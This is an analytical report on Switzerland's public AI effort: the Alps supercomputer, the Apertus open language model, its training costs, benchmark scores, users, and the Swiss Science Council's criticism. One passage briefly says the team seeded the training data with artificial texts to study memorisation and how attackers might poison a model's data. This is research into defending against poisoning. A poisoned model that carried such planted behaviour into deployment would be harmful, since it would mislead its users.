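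HEARTS has a cooperation agreement with the LUMI AI Factory, but this does not make Switzerland a co-owner of the machine. Switzerland could also get access to computers through full EuroHPC membership, because participating states can use the organisation's machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). It is unclear whether Switzerland has rejoined.

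### Does computing abroad fit the four dimensions?

Schulthess has not applied his four dimensions to his own proposal. The comparison would look roughly like this:

| Dimension | Alps in Lugano | A shared machine in Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | CSCS controls the site and the machine, but not the supply of chips | Switzerland is one partner among several, or has no share |
| Data | Swiss law applies | Finnish and EU law apply |
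| Models | Swiss teams can train their own while Alps is large enough | Swiss teams can train their own while they have access |
| Operation | Swiss institutions run the finished model | The same, if they bring the model home |

Computing abroad fits three of the dimensions reasonably well. A language model is a set of files, so a Swiss team could train it in Finland and then run it in Lugano or Bellinzona. Schulthess includes compliance with the law in his definition of data sovereignty but does not specify Swiss law. The location matters little for a model trained on public web pages, but it could matter a great deal for hospital records.

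Schulthess's idea of sovereignty without autonomy is weakest on infrastructure. Switzerland helped to buy LUMI, then lost influence over it because of a political dispute unrelated to computing. A country that trains its models abroad can keep them if it loses access to the machines, but it may be unable to train new ones. Training in northern Europe therefore fits his idea only if Switzerland has a secure share in the machines there.

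Schulthess's slides also show an "Alps data hypercube" in Bologna, beside the archive of the European weather centre ECMWF. CSCS appears to have placed part of its system in a partner's data centre, close to the data. It could do the same with computing hardware in Scandinavia and keep more control than it has over LUMI, though it would also bear more of the cost.

### What a small country can sustain

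Schulthess closed his April 2026 talk with the advice to "invest in things we can sustain". He recommended open-source software and models, and collaboration on data and infrastructure.

OpenCHAMI is his best example for software. If one manufacturer loses interest, the other members can continue the work. An example for data came a few months later, when CSCS received a copy of 100 petabytes of NASA's climate and environmental data, as Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputer fed with a vast trove of NASA data* (2026) reported.

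The advice is harder to apply to models. Anyone can keep using an open model after its developers stop working on it, but the model becomes outdated, and replacing it requires another round of pre-training, for which Alps will soon be too small. Schulthess's advice could therefore support a shared European model, or further training of other groups' open models, at least as well as a new Swiss model every few years. He does not say in his slides which he prefers.

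### ICAIN and access for poorer countries

Schulthess also presented the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) in January 2025. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), ETH Zurich and EPFL had launched it with international partners at the World Economic Forum in Davos a year earlier. It is meant to give researchers, particularly in developing countries, access to computing power and expertise for work on the United Nations' development goals. According to the FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024), the network can use two of the world's most powerful supercomputers and began with three pilot projects alongside Data Science Africa, an organisation that trains and connects African data scientists.

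Schulthess's examples came from farming and weather. One project aims to detect plant diseases early from the light that leaves reflect or absorb. Another compares measurements from African weather stations with ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather that developers use to train AI forecasting models. Errors in ERA5 can carry over into those models' forecasts, so the comparison is useful wherever weather stations are scarce.

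ICAIN fits his rule against commercial work, but it too relies on subsidised computing time, and Alps is full. Neither Schulthess nor the foreign ministry has said how many GPU hours the network receives.

### AI safety and regulation

Schulthess's known remarks on AI safety and regulation are brief. In January 2025 he listed safety, meaning anticipating and reducing risks, as one of ICAIN's three values. He also named copyright, data protection and the "legislative and societal handling" of AI as open issues, but proposed no rules.

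In their September 2025 slides, Bianco, Schulthess and colleagues go slightly further and include two safety steps in the life of a model. Developers should align it with "Swiss values" so that society and small businesses will adopt it, and a wider community should test it for bias, falsehoods, privacy leaks and misinformation. The slides do not define Swiss values or mention the loss of human control over advanced AI.

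## Does the evidence support a national academic AI effort?

The evidence supports public AI training as research and as a way to build skills. The evidence for Apertus as an alternative to commercial models is weaker. Swiss universities and CSCS have shown that they can train a large language model at a moderate cost and publish what others need to study it. But the model performs well below commercial systems, and universities outside the ETH Domain doubt that the effort serves them.

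### The argument for building

Imanol Schlag, an ETH Zurich researcher and one of the three leaders of Apertus, made the case for a national academic AI effort in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* in April 2026. He argued that a few private companies, mainly in the United States and China, control AI. They disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't reproduce their models, and they neglect many languages. A model's developer controls how it behaves, and its operator can see users' data.

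Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, attribute much of the harm done by AI to the business strategies of the companies that sell it. They argue that a public developer could respect the wishes of copyright holders, use renewable energy and offer its model at cost, like a utility.

Another argument for a national effort is scientific. Researchers studying how training data shapes a model need the data and copies of the model from different stages of training. Companies rarely release either, so public researchers have to train large models themselves, which takes a machine like Alps.

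### What the Apertus team built

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that the team trained both on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from 1,811 languages. About 40 per cent of the text was not in English.

The team published the finished models, intermediate versions, and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. OSAI Index's *Apertus*, an outside assessment of openness, confirms that the base model's training data is available and documented.

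The team added artificial texts to the training data so that researchers can study how a model memorises passages and how an attacker might poison its data. It also changed the training method to stop the model from memorising passages word for word. In the team's tests, this worked even for texts repeated 128 times during training. Because the training data is open, outsiders can repeat such tests.

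A written charter of eleven articles, meant to give Apertus Swiss values, guides the model's behaviour on controversial topics. The articles cover matters such as preventing harm, human agency and collective decision-making. The team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter, and then used the scores in further training. The team tested Qwen's scoring on answers it had used Qwen to make worse, so the test did not show whether people would agree with the scores.

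Public support for the charter is also less certain than it looks. According to Sanders and Schneier, the team surveyed about 140 Swiss residents and found 97 per cent agreement on average. That figure excludes neutral answers, and few people would reject principles as general as preventing harm.

### How much computing Apertus used

Published figures for the 70-billion-parameter model range from 6 to 10 million GPU hours. They differ mainly in what they include:

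| Basis | GPU hours | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens at 723 tokens per second per GPU | 5.8 million | Training at full speed, without interruptions |
| Technical report | About 6 million | The main run, without loading, failures or downtime |
| 4,096 GPUs for 90 days | 8.8 million | A realistic run, including overheads |
| Schlag's estimate | Perhaps 10 million | The main run plus experiments |

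Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that their figure of 6 million GPU hours is an underestimate. They estimate that repeating the run would take 90 days on a system that already works well. The actual run took several months on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs. Their energy figure of 5 gigawatt-hours is consistent with the 8.8 million GPU hours, at 560 watts per chip. The best available figure for the whole project is 10 million GPU hours, which equals the initiative's entire initial allocation.

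Some of the overhead came from problems that CSCS engineers had to solve. Training speed varied widely until they moved the data to faster storage and switched off a faulty feature in Nvidia's driver. A fault in the Linux operating system crashed nodes until the engineers patched it. The technical report documents these repairs, so other public centres can use them. The repairs are also good evidence for the argument about skills, because a university that only uses finished models does not gain this experience.

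### What it cost

In the January 2025 presentation with VandeVondele, Schulthess put electricity use for 2025 at 90 gigawatt-hours and its cost at CHF 20.7 million, or CHF 0.23 per kilowatt-hour. Dividing that cost by the 94 million GPU hours Alps can supply in a year gives about CHF 0.22 per GPU hour. This assumes that every GH200 chip runs all year and that these chips use all the electricity.

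Lower use would raise the cost per GPU hour. But consuming 90 gigawatt-hours would require running at the full 10-megawatt limit all year, so the actual bill was probably smaller. At CHF 0.22 per GPU hour, the electricity for 10 million GPU hours costs about CHF 2.2 million.

The hardware costs more than the electricity. Schulthess estimated that Alps would have cost CHF 400 million if CSCS had not ordered it in 2020. He did not give the price CSCS paid, but CHF 400 million can serve as an upper estimate. Spread over six years of full use, that comes to about CHF 0.71 per GPU hour. Electricity brings the total to CHF 0.93 per GPU hour, or roughly CHF 9 million for Apertus.

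Sanders and Schneier estimate that the same computing would have cost USD 36 million to 100 million at commercial rates of USD 6 to 10 per hour. They do not name a provider, and a large customer would probably pay less. The Swiss figure excludes buildings, storage and staff, including the roughly 20 researchers who worked mainly on Apertus for six months and about 80 other contributors. Even so, a public machine that is always in full use is probably much cheaper than renting. The computing hours lost to other scientists may matter more than the money.

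### How good the model is

The technical report compares Apertus with two kinds of model. Developers of "fully open" models publish the data and code as well as the model. Developers of "open-weight" models release only the model itself, which anyone can download and run. These are some of the results for the larger Apertus model, in per cent:

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B (fully open) | Llama 70B (open-weight) | Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) |
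|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Cause and effect in many languages (XCOPA) | 69.8 | 60.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 57.0 | 50.6 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 60.2 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

The first two rows compare the chat versions (using Llama 3.3), and the other three compare the base models (using Llama 3.1). Meta makes Llama, Alibaba makes Qwen, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, makes OLMo.

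Apertus is strongest in languages other than English, and on XCOPA it beat every model in the comparison. But a Chinese model from 2024 scored considerably higher than Apertus on Swiss knowledge, which weakens the claim that a country needs its own model to be well represented. The smaller Apertus model scored 62.1 per cent on Swiss knowledge, more than the larger one, although the larger one needs about nine times as much computing for the same text.

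Both versions were weak in mathematics and programming. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most rival models, unlike Apertus, had received extra training on problems with checkable answers.

Salathé (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, called Apertus the best fully open academic model in the world but said it could not compare with commercial models, for resource and legal reasons. Salathé is an insider who co-led the initiative's health research. His praise depends on the word "academic", since the smaller OLMo 2 scored higher in English. His view that Apertus trails commercial models is well supported. According to Sanders and Schneier, OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month before Apertus, scored above 92 per cent on MMLU.

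### Version 1.5 and its users

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. According to CSCS (2026), it accepts images and sound as well as text, follows instructions better and can reason through a problem before answering. Schlag said in the announcement that Apertus was not meant to compete with the most advanced commercial models.

The team continued training the old model instead of starting again. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* reports additional training on 2 trillion tokens for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller one. At the speed of the first run, 2 trillion tokens would take about 0.8 million GPU hours. Training on images, sound and longer texts probably raised that figure, but an update still needs far less computing than a new model.

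Version 1.5 cannot use its reasoning mode and external tools together. This is a serious limit for AI agents, which must plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Version 2 was not out by 20 November 2026, when the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* still listed 1.5 as the current version. Salathé expected version 2 in the winter of 2026/27.

In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) reported more than four million downloads. Download counts are a weak measure of use, since one person can download a model many times. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 models derived from Apertus.

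The known uses suit the model's strengths:

- Ticino's migration office benefits most from the canton's translation system.
- The Basel news outlet Bajour uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.
- EPFL researchers used it as one basis for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical language models.
- AI Singapore adapted it for South-East Asian languages because it could check exactly what data the model had learned from.

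Persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026) reports that Apertus has also become clearly better at translating into Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, with help from a translation system built by the Romansh language organisation.

Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, has partnered with the Apertus team and gives it feedback volunteered by users of its AI assistant Lumo, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). This could help with a weakness of the first version of Apertus, which the team trained without direct human feedback.

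Companies disagree about whether Apertus is ready for their customers. Artificialy, an AI firm in Ticino, told Ibrahim that it often prefers Apertus for translation between the national languages. The Zurich agency Liip had not used it in any client project. Liip found version 1.5 better at giving only answers that the sources support, but still behind commercial models. Artificialy's head of language processing, Federico Magnolfi, estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it was released.

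Universities are also not well suited to maintaining a product. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that much of the work on a model for public use does not lead to publications or count towards tenure. Supporters have founded a cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, to work with the initiative. The team promises new model weights at least every six months, partly to act on requests to delete personal data. On that schedule, the next release is due in January 2027.

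### The Science Council's criticism

The Swiss Science Council, which advises the federal government, examined whether researchers have the computing they need. For *Synergise. Strategise. Realise*, published in May 2026, the council interviewed thirteen Swiss organisations in higher education and four foreign supercomputing centres. It later asked five of the Swiss organisations for their views on its recommendations.

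The Council reports a perception that the Swiss AI Initiative benefits the ETH Domain more than the country as a whole. It does not say how many of the organisations held this view, and it gives no figures on who uses the computing time. The perception is still plausible, given the initiative's early eligibility rules and its list of funded projects. The initiative relaxed those rules three months after the report appeared, but it is unclear whether the report prompted the change.

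The interviews also revealed more general problems. Some researchers found it very difficult to get computing time through CSCS's User Lab. Most of the Swiss institutions were losing AI experts to industry, and some experts worked partly for companies because they could get enough computing power there. These findings support public investment in computing, though not necessarily in a national language model.

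The Council recommends a system with three levels:

- international and national supercomputers, such as LUMI and Alps, for the most demanding work
- a new national service for the many researchers who need less powerful machines, which an organisation such as Switch, the universities' IT foundation, could provide
- regional centres with AI experts who advise users and direct them to the right machine

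The federal government would appoint an independent board of experts to design and monitor the system. The Council wants the board to have real decision-making power, by law if necessary. It also calls for long-term funding but does not estimate the system's cost.

CSCS would remain the national provider, but under new governance so that no single institution's interests could dominate it. The Council does not specify a new legal form. Some of the foreign centres went further and advised separating CSCS from ETH Zurich. A separate reform plan would move CSCS into a digital unit within the ETH Domain, which would loosen its tie to ETH Zurich but not address the complaint that the ETH Domain gets priority. Interviewees also praised CSCS as visionary and credited it with helping to set up LUMI.

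In its press release, the Swiss Science Council (2026) described the situation as one of "development opportunities" and did not mention the complaint about the ETH Domain.

The proposed board would decide about computing infrastructure, not about how Apertus behaves. Sanders and Schneier, who support the project, note that its scientists deliberately keep it independent of political institutions and do not want to give up authority over it. This independence protects research from political interference but weakens the democratic argument for public AI, because a small group of academics wrote the charter and decides how to apply it.

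### Buying, adapting or sharing

Switzerland could rent computing from large cloud companies. Many organisations interviewed by the Swiss Science Council considered this unaffordable and worried about data protection and dependence on the providers. Some rent cloud computing to cover peaks in demand, which is sensible because a public machine is cost-effective only when it is kept busy.

Adapting an existing open-weight model is a stronger alternative. AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch but later mostly adapted models from Google and Alibaba. Adaptation avoids nearly all the cost of pre-training and starts from a more capable model. Privacy alone is not a reason to train a Swiss model, because Ticino could keep sensitive documents in-house by running Qwen or Llama on its own servers, just as it does with Apertus.

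Adapting a commercial model leaves its original training data undisclosed, and the company that makes it can stop releasing new versions. Schlag also argues that such models cannot meet the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act. AI Singapore's decision to build a version on Apertus shows that some developers value known training data enough to accept a weaker model. Research on training itself requires a fully open model, but it does not have to be Swiss. OLMo is already fully open, although it focuses on English.

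Sharing the work with other countries would preserve more of the benefits. One proposal in the Council's interviews was for several countries to build a very large computing centre together, pre-train base models there and refine them at home. Switzerland would have to agree with its partners on data and languages, but it could still apply its own charter and train models for its own needs. The proposal also fits Schulthess's view that the largest machines belong abroad. The Apertus team has begun to look for partners, and in September 2026 it reported on a meeting of open-model developers about global collaboration.
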